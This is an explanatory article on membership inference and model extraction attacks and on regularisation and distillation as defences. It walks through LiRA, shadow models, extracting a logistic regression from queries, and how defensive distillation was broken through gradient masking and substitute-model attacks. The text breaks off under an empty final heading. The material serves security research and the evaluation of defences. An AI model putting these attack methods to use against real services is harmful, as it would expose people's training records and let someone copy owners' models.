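# Regularisation and distillation as defences against membership inference and model extraction

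## What can an attacker infer from a trained model, and how is success measured?

Regularisation is any change to training that keeps a machine-learning model from fitting its training records too closely. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers adopted both techniques to get models that are more accurate or need less computation to run, and security researchers later proposed them as defences against two attacks. In membership inference, an attacker decides whether a given record was in a model's training set, which harms the people whose records were used. In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to queries to build a copy of the model or of its abilities, which harms the model's owner.

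The papers that gave membership inference and model extraction their present form appeared within weeks of each other in 2016. Google, Amazon and others had already begun selling machine learning as an online service, in which a customer uploads data, the service trains a model, and users pay for its predictions on inputs they send.

### The two attacks

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, posed the problem of membership inference for such services. The attacker has a record, can query a model, and tries to determine whether the record was in the training set. In their example, a hospital chooses drug doses with a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease. The attack reveals only whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set, but here that is enough to show that the patient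 has the disease.

Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. If a model learns a true correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disorder, anyone can apply it to a stranger, whether or not the stranger's data was used in training. No training method can prevent this without making the model useless. Membership inference concerns only what the model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

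*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) was the main early demonstration of model extraction. With no prior knowledge of a model's parameters or training data, Tramèr et al. copied logistic regressions, neural networks and decision trees almost exactly, including models hosted by BigML and Amazon. The simplest case is a logistic regression with d input features, which turns an input x into a confidence p such that log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, where w and b are the secret parameters. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for w and b. Larger networks are harder to solve algebraically, so attackers usually collect many query-and-answer pairs and train a substitute model on them.

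Model extraction threatens the income that owners earn from their models. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on protecting models against theft, describes how a provider uses private data, expertise and computing power to build a model, then charges clients for each prediction. A client with a good substitute no longer needs to pay. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) adds that attackers can inspect the copy on their own machines and use it to prepare further attacks on the original. Success is measured by how closely the copy agrees with the original on new inputs (its fidelity) or how well it performs the same task, and the attacker's effort is measured by the number of queries.

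Model inversion and training-data extraction are easily confused with membership inference and model extraction because their names are similar. Model inversion recovers typical features of a class, such as an average face, and training-data extraction recovers individual training examples. Membership inference only determines whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data, and model extraction copies the model itself.

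### Black-box and white-box access

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be a full list of class probabilities, the top few, or just the predicted class. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's architecture and learned parameters, and can follow the computation through every layer. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), who surveyed more than a hundred papers in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, consider a working black-box attack more dangerous because it needs so little access to the model. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, white-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the worst case.

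*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which white-box membership inference gained at most a little over black-box methods, since a model's final loss on a record is the strongest single clue to membership. The comparison hardly matters for extraction, because an attacker with white-box access already has the parameters.

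### Regularisation, distillation and temperature

Training a classifier lowers its loss on the training records. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so a p of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a p of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. With enough training, a large network can fit every record it has, including mislabelled ones, and it may then overfit, meaning it does much better on those records than on new ones. One of the models that Shokri and colleagues attacked, which Google's service had trained on location data, classified 100% of its training records and 66% of the test records correctly.

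Among the standard regularisation methods, weight decay penalises large parameters, dropout switches off random units during training, data augmentation adds shifted or flipped copies of the inputs, and early stopping ends training before the model fits the data too closely. They are used as defences against membership inference because an attacker has little evidence of which records were used for training if the model behaves similarly on training records and new ones. How far this holds has to be tested empirically, since *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) proved that overfitting is sufficient for a membership leak but not necessary.

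*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the modern form of distillation, which aims to transfer the abilities of a large, slow model, the teacher, to a small one. An ordinary training label is "hard", meaning that it names only the correct class. The teacher instead produces a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. For a picture of a BMW, it might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities contain much of what the teacher has learned.

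A network computes a raw score z for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. For three classes with raw scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 5, dividing the scores by 5 gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The classes stay in the same order, but their probabilities move closer together, and each approaches one third as T grows.

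The flattening matters because a confident teacher's small probabilities have almost no effect on the student's training at T = 1. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while another 2 might have those figures reversed. To make such differences affect training, the teacher produces its soft labels at a high temperature. The student trains at that same temperature, then runs at T = 1 once trained. In one experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave that class for images of other digits.

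That result indicates that soft labels carry information about data the student never saw, and some of it could concern individual records. This weakens the case for distillation as a privacy defence, which rests on the student not needing the original records. Distillation is also the standard way to extract a model, with the attacker training a substitute on the target model's outputs without the owner's consent.

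"Defensive distillation" strictly refers to the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which trains a network on soft labels at high temperature to resist adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. The method was not designed to prevent membership inference or model extraction.

### From a loss threshold to the likelihood ratio

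The simplest membership attack, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, needs one query. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a fixed threshold. Training lowers the loss on members, so on average the guess is better than chance. But the attack uses the same threshold for every record, so it can mistake easy non-members for members. A clear photograph of a horse gets a low loss from any decent model, even if it was not in the training set.

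Shokri and colleagues used more of the model's output and used machine learning to find the pattern. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training set and trains a number of shadow models on it, if possible with the same algorithm or commercial service, to learn how the target behaves with and without a record. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can query it with those records and an equal number of others, and label the resulting probability lists "in" or "out". The attacker then trains one attack model per class to tell the labelled lists apart, and applies it to the target's output on the record in question.

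An attacker can train shadow models without real data. One method is to start with random records and alter them until the target model classifies them with high confidence. On models trained on 10,000 retail purchase records, where a blind guess is right half the time, the attack's median precision across classes was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's default configuration. With only synthetic shadow data, it still reached 90% against Google's. Many of the targets were badly overfitted, though. The neural networks that Shokri and colleagues trained on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had test accuracies of only 60% and 20%, well below those of later networks.

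The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) also uses shadow models, but it does not apply the same standard to every record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) treats membership inference as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the target's training set included the record or that it did not. For one record, the attack works as follows.

1. Draw many random training sets from data like the target's, and train a shadow model on each, so that half of them (the IN models) have the record and half (the OUT models) do not.
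2. Ask every shadow model for its confidence p in the record's correct class and convert it to the score log(p/(1 − p)). Raw confidences pile up near 0 and 1, while these scores follow a bell curve fairly well.
3. Fit one bell curve to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores. This takes only four numbers, two means and two variances.
4. Query the target model and convert its confidence in the same way.
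5. Divide the height of the IN curve at that score by the height of the OUT curve. A ratio above a chosen threshold means "member".

Suppose the target's confidence is 0.99, which gives a score of log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Suppose also that the shadow models' average score is 5 when trained with the record (IN) and 2 when trained without it (OUT), both with a standard deviation of 1. The observed score is 0.4 from the IN mean and 2.6 from the OUT mean, so it is exp(−0.4²/2) / exp(−2.6²/2) = exp(3.3), or about 27, times as likely if the record was a member. For an easier record with an OUT mean of 4.5 and the same IN mean and standard deviations, a confidence of 0.99 gives a ratio of about 0.93, which is almost no evidence either way. A global loss threshold would treat the two records identically because their losses are the same.

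The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, at a given false-alarm rate, thresholding the exact likelihood ratio catches at least as many true cases as any other test. LiRA only approximates this test, since it uses one score rather than the whole model and assumes that scores follow bell curves. The computation is manageable at small scale. Carlini and colleagues choose the random training sets so that the same shadow models, 256 in most of their experiments, can be used to test every record, and a CIFAR-10 model took them six minutes to train. Their offline version omits the IN models and measures only how surprising the target's confidence would be for a non-member. In the example above, a non-member would score 4.6 or more about 0.5% of the time.

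### Why average accuracy misleads

Early papers reported an attack's accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues object to this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on anyone. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but Attack B is practically useless, while Attack A exposes some people completely.

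The same is true of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ordinary regularisation, to 92% test accuracy. The loss-threshold attack reached 60% accuracy against it. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its accuracy came from images with very high losses, which it reliably identified as non-members. Identifying non-members is of little use to an attacker who wants to find patients in a disease register.

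They therefore proposed measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (TPR at low FPR), which is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a small fraction of non-members, often 0.1%. Their comparison of attacks under identical conditions, with well-regularised models, shows how much the two measures differ.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
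|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained attack model | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Guesses on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The third row is an earlier attack that picks out unusual records and makes no confident guess about the others. It has the lowest accuracy of the four, but at a low false-positive rate it beats both attacks above it. A defence that passed the older accuracy test may therefore have faced an attack that could not confidently identify any member.

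The false-positive rate has to be so low because members are usually rare. If half the candidates are members, an attack with a TPR of 8.4% at 0.1% FPR is right in 99% of its accusations. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the same attack is right in only about 46% of them. Jebreel and colleagues tested LiRA on the assumption that at most 10% of candidates were members, and let the attacker set the threshold only from shadow models, since a real attacker lacks the target's membership list. LiRA's accusations, nearly always right under the usual protocol, became substantially less reliable, and the set of records it flagged at very low false-positive rates changed a good deal from one training run to the next. They still treat LiRA as the strongest attack available to someone with enough shadow models. Their results concern how far an outsider can trust a single accusation, which is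 a narrower question than whether the model leaks.

### The most exposed record

TPR at low FPR has a blind spot of its own, because it still counts members across the whole dataset. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, make the point with an absurd defence that they call "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training set and 0 if not. For that person there is no privacy whatever. For everyone else the output contains nothing, so an attacker can do no better than accuse members and non-members at the same rate. Over a dataset D the result is

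TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack can reach a TPR of at most 0.102%, hardly distinguishable from guessing. Adding more records makes the score look better still, and the named person gains nothing.

In ordinary training too, an attack can succeed far more often on the most exposed record than on records overall. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on undefended CIFAR-10 models and found a TPR of 4% at 0.1% FPR over all records. They then trained 20,000 models to measure the attack on each image separately. For a single record, the false-positive rate is the share of training runs without that record in which the attack wrongly reports it as present. For the most exposed image, the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a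 bird on a car) or odd (a boat on land). A model cannot get such images right by learning general rules, so it has to memorise them.

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for each defence they test, so Aerni and colleagues instead use canaries, which are unusual records placed in the training set to stand for the most exposed ones. They gave 500 CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels and randomly included or left out each one when training each of 64 models. This yields 32,000 observations, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the attack's success on the canaries closely matched its success on the single worst image. Using the 500 most exposed natural images as canaries gave a success rate of only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly down the list. Canaries that resemble each other, such as 500 images of boats on land, would also fail because the model would learn that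 boats can be on land.

Aerni and colleagues chose the planted, wrongly labelled images to be as exposed as the most vulnerable record in the real dataset, and on CIFAR-10 they were. The population figure is suitable for measuring how many records an attacker can pick out, but a defence that promises privacy to each person in the data has to be judged by how well it protects the most exposed person. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure produces, sets the same standard.

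### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Confidence masking, which hides or distorts a model's confidence while its predicted labels still leak information about membership, shows why such attacks are needed. If a service adds random noise to its probabilities but leaves the top class unchanged, LiRA may fail because it relies on the confidence. An attacker who knows about the noise can instead use a label-only attack, which queries the model with many altered versions of a record and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. Models tend to keep predicting the correct label under larger alterations if the record was in their training set. The model still contains the memorised record, because the noise only changes its reported confidence.

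Weak testing had earlier made defences against adversarial examples look stronger than they were. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although nearly all had been tested against adaptive attacks. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One defence had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack because it made the network's output jump erratically, which left the usual attack with no usable gradient to follow. Averaging over 20,000 tiny changes to the input restored a usable gradient, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

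Evaluators also need to adapt membership inference attacks to defences that depart from ordinary training. If a method trains first on unlabelled images and then on labels, memorisation can happen in either stage, and a standard version of LiRA that uses the final confidence may miss what the model memorised in the first stage. Distillation raises the same concern, since the model exposed to the attacker is not the one trained on the records. Evaluators need different canaries too, because a training stage that ignores labels cannot memorise a wrong one. Mislabelled images, the best canaries for ordinary training, would therefore make such a defence look safer than it is.

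## What was defensive distillation built for, and why did it fail?

Defensive distillation was designed to protect classifiers from adversarial examples, such as a slightly altered photograph of a car that people still recognise but a network labels a cat. The defence looked very strong in its first tests but failed within months. Its name later reappeared in work on membership inference.

### How the method works

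In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues adapted ordinary distillation by keeping the teacher and student the same size, because they wanted resistance to attack rather than a smaller model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a network on the ordinary hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
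2. Run this network on its own training data at the same temperature and record its soft label for each example.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same data, using the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the second network at T = 1.

They gave two reasons why this should help. The first was that it should reduce overfitting. A hard label pushes a network towards complete confidence, even when a badly written 7 could be a 1. A soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" records the ambiguity, which discourages the second network from fitting each example too tightly.

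The second reason concerns the gradient, which measures how much each output changes when a pixel changes. Most attacks of the time used it to choose which pixels to alter. For class i and pixel x_j, the gradient of the softmax output is

∂p_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · p_i · Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

For fixed raw scores z, a higher T gives a smaller gradient. Papernot and colleagues expected the network to keep this lower sensitivity in its weights after T went back to 1, but they presented this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

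They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had published earlier. It uses gradients to rank the pixels and sets the most influential ones to an extreme value until the network outputs the class the attacker chose. The attack fails if it needs to change more than 112 pixels, which is 14% of a digit image. They took 100 test images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, and tried to make the network assign every image to each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at T = 100 cut the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the gradients shrank by factors of up to 10^30.

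### Why the gradient disappeared

The argument about sensitivity depends on the raw scores staying fixed, but training changes them. A network that trains with its scores divided by T can reach the same probabilities by making the scores about T times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST. The sum of the absolute values of an image's raw scores averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

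Suppose two classes have raw scores 100 apart. During training at T = 100, the softmax works with a gap of 1 and gives the leading class a probability of 0.73. At T = 1 the gap is the full 100, and the other class gets a probability of about e^−100, or 4 × 10^−44. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the leading probability to exactly 1. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), which was 0.20 during training and is now 0. The softmax has saturated, so an attacker who computes the gradient gets zero for every pixel and has no direction to follow.

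Saturation could also explain the enormous reduction in gradients seen in the original tests. A logit gap of 69 makes the slope about 10^−30.

None of this makes the network harder to fool. A classifier picks the class with the highest raw score, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which is highest. The decision boundary, where two classes tie, stays in the same place, so an altered image that crosses it at T = 100 also crosses it at T = 1.

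Attackers can avoid the softmax by using the gradients of the raw scores. The first published version of JSMA did this, but it failed on distilled networks for another reason. It gives equal weight to changes in every class's raw score, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target class's score by 10 if the same pixel raises another class's score by 15, even when that other class's probability stays near zero. Distillation enlarges all the scores, and these irrelevant changes grow with them.

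### The Carlini and Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner then repaired JSMA with two small changes. They divided the raw scores by T before the softmax, which restored a usable gradient, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST networks distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed more pixels. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

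Their full paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaced JSMA with attacks that do not depend on the softmax at all. The main version searches for the change δ to an image that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

The first term is the size of the change. The second falls as the raw score of the target class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once t leads by a margin κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term uses only differences between raw scores, so saturation does not affect it.

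Carlini and Wagner built three versions of their attack, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change to an image. All three succeeded on 100% of images, both on ordinary networks and on networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average change each version needed when the target class was chosen at random, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Size of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
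|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That slightly overstates the result for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances rose by about 80%. But the distances were tiny to begin with, and the attacker still succeeded every time. A largest change of 0.023 is about 6 steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image.

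They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. In the original experiments, JSMA's success rate had fallen as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and about 0.5% at T = 100. With the new attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. Raising the temperature had stopped JSMA from working but left the network about as easy to fool as before.

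### Attacks that need no gradient from the target

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network also fools another trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore build them on an undefended network and use them against the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner tested this by raising κ, which makes the first network misclassify the examples with more confidence. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all examples transferred at a κ of about 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one was harder, but the rate still reached 100% at a κ of 40.

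This test assumes that the attacker has data to train an undefended network. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and others, showed how to attack a target without its training data, its parameters or even its probabilities. The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, 100 digit images in some experiments, uses the target to label them, and trains a substitute model on the results. The attacker then shifts each input in the direction that most affects the substitute's output, gets the target's labels for the new inputs, and retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. After a few rounds, the attacker builds adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target.

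The set doubles each round, so three rounds from 100 images take 800 queries. With that many queries and a simple logistic regression as the substitute, 96.19% of the adversarial examples fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, and 88.94% fooled one hosted by Google. The attack begins like model extraction, but it does not need an accurate copy. On traffic signs, a substitute with only 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred as well as those from substitutes with 71% accuracy.

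Defensive distillation does not stop this attack, because the attacker never uses the distilled network's gradients. The substitute is trained at an ordinary temperature and has normal gradients. The researchers called the underlying problem gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that attackers use but leaves the model's errors in place. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that an attacker can get past any such defence with transferred examples. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs no substitute. It uses only the target's final decisions and also broke defensive distillation.

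### What the inventors answered

Papernot and McDaniel tested their defence again in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), published in the same month as Carlini and Wagner's first note. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, this attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at T = 100.

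The result extends the original claim to a second existing attack, but the short report neither mentions nor runs the Carlini and Wagner attack that broke the defence. The fast gradient sign method also depends on the same gradient that saturation removes. When Carlini and Wagner applied their repair to this method and divided the raw scores by T, distillation still stopped it, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted version of the method does get past defensive distillation. Either way, the failure of a fast, crude attack is weak evidence of robustness when stronger attacks fool the network every time.

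In the second and more direct reply, *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that both the substitute attack and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack defeat the original method, and attributed the second failure to gradient masking. They proposed a new version that keeps T at 1 throughout, giving up the high temperature that had defined the defence.

In the new version, the first network labels each training image several times with dropout left on, so that random units switch off and its raw scores vary from pass to pass. The amount of variation, σ(x), measures how uncertain the network is about image x. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and its training label for x is split as follows:

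- the outlier class gets α · σ(x)/σ_max
- the correct class gets 1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max

Here σ_max is the largest variation for any training image, and α is a constant, set to 0.9 in the main experiments. An image with half that variation gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its correct class. The second network should learn to send strange inputs to the outlier class, where the defender can reject them. An extra penalty in the loss is meant to deal with very small alterations.

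On MNIST the new network classified 97.28% of ordinary test images correctly, against 98.41% for an undefended one, and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of them. It correctly classified or rejected a large share of images moderately altered by JSMA or the fast gradient method. Attacks crafted on substitute models did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the new version does not merely mask gradients. The optimisation attack still evaded the defence under a range of settings. The new version was a different method, and the 2015 method remained broken. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it covered only handwritten digits.

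### From adversarial examples to membership inference

The original paper's idea that soft labels reduce overfitting helps explain the later move to privacy, since less overfitting might also mean fewer membership leaks. Papernot and colleagues also argued that, at a suitable temperature, two training sets that differ in one example produce almost the same soft labels. This resembles a privacy guarantee but applies only to the labels. The second network still trains on every original record and can memorise it. Later privacy defences change which data the second network sees, so they need to be judged separately.

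Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance*, used the name "defensive distillation" for a defence against membership inference. They attacked networks that identify speakers from three-second recordings, where membership could reveal, for example, that someone has enrolled with a bank that uses voices as passwords. Their attacker used a shadow model trained on other speakers and an attack model that received only the three highest probabilities. Without a defence, the attack was 87.9% accurate on LibriSpeech, which contains clean recordings, and 82.8% accurate on VOiCES, which contains recordings with background noise and echo. Against targets trained with defensive distillation at T = 100, its accuracy fell to 52.8% and 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

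Lomnitz and colleagues applied their defences only to the target model, and they describe no attack adapted to distillation. The attack model had therefore learned to recognise members from the outputs of an ordinary network, but was then given outputs on a different scale.

The attack's errors suggest that the network's scores had probably saturated, giving near-certainty for members and non-members alike. On LibriSpeech, as the temperature rose from 1 to 100, the share of members the attack identified rose from 79.4% to 99.6%, while the share of its member labels that were correct fell from 87.8% to 51.9%. At T = 100 it labelled more than 90% of non-members as members. Lomnitz and colleagues had expected distillation to spread the probabilities over all the classes, but an attack model that associates confidence with membership would then have labelled very few candidates as members.

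If so, the defence is a form of confidence masking. A much simpler attack supports this reading. The distilled LibriSpeech network identified the speaker correctly in 96.8% of its training recordings and 89.1% of the test recordings. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the network identifies the speaker correctly would be right about 54% of the time on an even mix of the two, slightly more often than the trained attack model. On VOiCES, where the figures are 95.6% and 81.2%, the same rule would be right about 57% of the time. It needs neither probabilities nor shadow models, and it works only because the network is still more accurate on its training recordings.

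A stronger attacker could distil the shadow models at the same temperature, so that the attack model learns from outputs like the target's. If the service reports its probabilities to enough digits, the attacker could also undo the saturation, because log p_i − log p_j equals the difference between the raw scores of classes i and j, and dividing that by T gives the gap in the softmax's input during training. The study did find a benefit on VOiCES, where distillation raised test accuracy from 77.8% to 81.2% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, but on LibriSpeech that gap widened from 4.5 to 7.7 percentage points.

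## How far does ordinary regularisation protect training records?

On the distilled speaker networks, a simple rule beat a trained attack. The rule guesses "member" whenever the model gives the right answer, so it relies on the model being more accurate on training records than on new ones. Regularisation is meant to narrow that difference in accuracy.

### Why overfitting reveals membership

Yeom and colleagues introduced the rule in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. Suppose an attacker faces an even mix of members and non-members, and the model correctly classifies a share a_R of its training records and a share a_E of new ones. The rule is right about every member the model gets right and every non-member it gets wrong, so its accuracy is

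½ · a_R + ½ · (1 − a_E) = (1 + g)/2

where g = a_R − a_E is the generalisation gap. If training accuracy is 97% and test accuracy is 69%, the gap is 28 points and the rule is right 64% of the time.

Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, compared this rule with the main attacks published by then. Except on MNIST, the best attack's margin over 50% accuracy was always less than 1.5 times the rule's. On MNIST, no attack exceeded 50% by more than 2 points. They concluded that no defence can work unless it closes the generalisation gap.

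A small gap between training and test accuracy does not make a model safe, because accuracy only counts whether the top class is correct, while the loss also depends on how confident the model is. For their 2026 re-evaluation of LiRA, Jebreel and colleagues trained a set of CIFAR-10 networks that classified 99.9% of training images and 93.6% of test images correctly. On an equal mix of the two, guessing that every correctly classified image was a training image would be right 53% of the time. But the average loss was 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on test images, which correspond to probabilities of about 99.7% and 80% for the correct class. The loss ratio, which is the test loss divided by the training loss, was 71. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of these networks' training images.

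A model with a small gap between training and test accuracy can still have memorised a few records. Memorising 25 unusual images out of 25,000 raises training accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021) point out in *Survey* that memorisation can begin before overfitting.

A theoretical analysis from King's College London (2025) found that LiRA-style attacks become less effective as a model's confidence comes closer to its real accuracy, and as its uncertainty rises, whether from noise in the data or from too little data.

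### What each method does to the loss

Weight decay penalises large parameters, which a network usually needs to push its raw scores far enough apart for near-certain probabilities. This keeps the training loss from getting very close to zero. Dropout makes it harder for the network to rely on a few units that respond to one particular record. Early stopping ends training around the point where the loss on new records levels off, because the training loss usually keeps falling after that.

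With data augmentation, the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Some forms, such as CutMix, also change the labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label in proportion to the area, which trains the network to divide its confidence. Label smoothing takes a share α of the probability in a hard label and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01, so confidence near 100% no longer minimises the training loss.

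Jebreel and colleagues varied augmentation, dropout and weight decay separately on CIFAR-10, using a standard image network and one version of LiRA. They started from the recipe in the original LiRA experiments, which uses random crops, flips and Cutout, a method that blanks out a square of the image.

| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 93.0% | 714 | 8.5% |
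| Starting point: crops, flips and Cutout | 93.8% | 26 | 5.9% |
| Starting point with 10% dropout | 92.8% | 5.1 | 3.2% |
| Starting point with 50% dropout | 90.0% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| Starting point with 10 times the weight decay | 92.2% | 2.1 | 1.4% |
| Starting point with 100 times the weight decay | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Crops, flips, rotation, colour changes and CutMix | 93.7% | 1.6 | 1.9% |
| The same with 10% dropout and twice the weight decay | 93.2% | 1.4 | 1.2% |

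Strong augmentation gave the best trade-off, cutting the attack's success by two thirds while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout and weight decay could match that protection, but only at settings that lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points. The network with the most weight decay leaked nothing because it had barely learned from its training data, so a low loss ratio means little without the accuracy figure.

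Early stopping similarly reduces both attack success and accuracy. Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks for 30 passes over the data. Stopping after 20 passes cut the loss-threshold attack's advantage over guessing by 25% and the network's accuracy by 3.4%. Stopping after two passes cut the advantage by 84% and the accuracy by 14%.

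### The early comparisons

In 2016, Shokri and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameters. It raised the target model's accuracy, but their attack still worked. They called regularisation necessary and useful, and warned that a heavier penalty could stop the attack but ruin the model.

Kaya and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of eight regularisation methods, using three image datasets. They tested the loss-threshold attack and an attack model trained on the full list of probabilities. Without regularisation, the threshold attack was right 84% of the time on CIFAR-100. When they tuned each method for the best test accuracy, as engineers ordinarily do, the attack's advantage fell on average by only 40% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 22% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. When they accepted a 5% loss of accuracy, random cropping cut the advantage by 87% and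 dropout by 40%.

Kaya and Dumitraş (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, found that using augmentation to improve accuracy did not reduce the risk of membership inference, and that using it for protection lowered accuracy. They also compared how different methods rank individual records by loss, and found that heavy augmentation acts much like training for less time.

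Both studies predate LiRA and measured average attack accuracy, so they don't show whether an attacker could still confidently identify a few people. Their networks were also weak by later standards, with 82% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 before regularisation in the 2020 study. The studies are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much protection a modern model gets.

### When regularisation raises the risk

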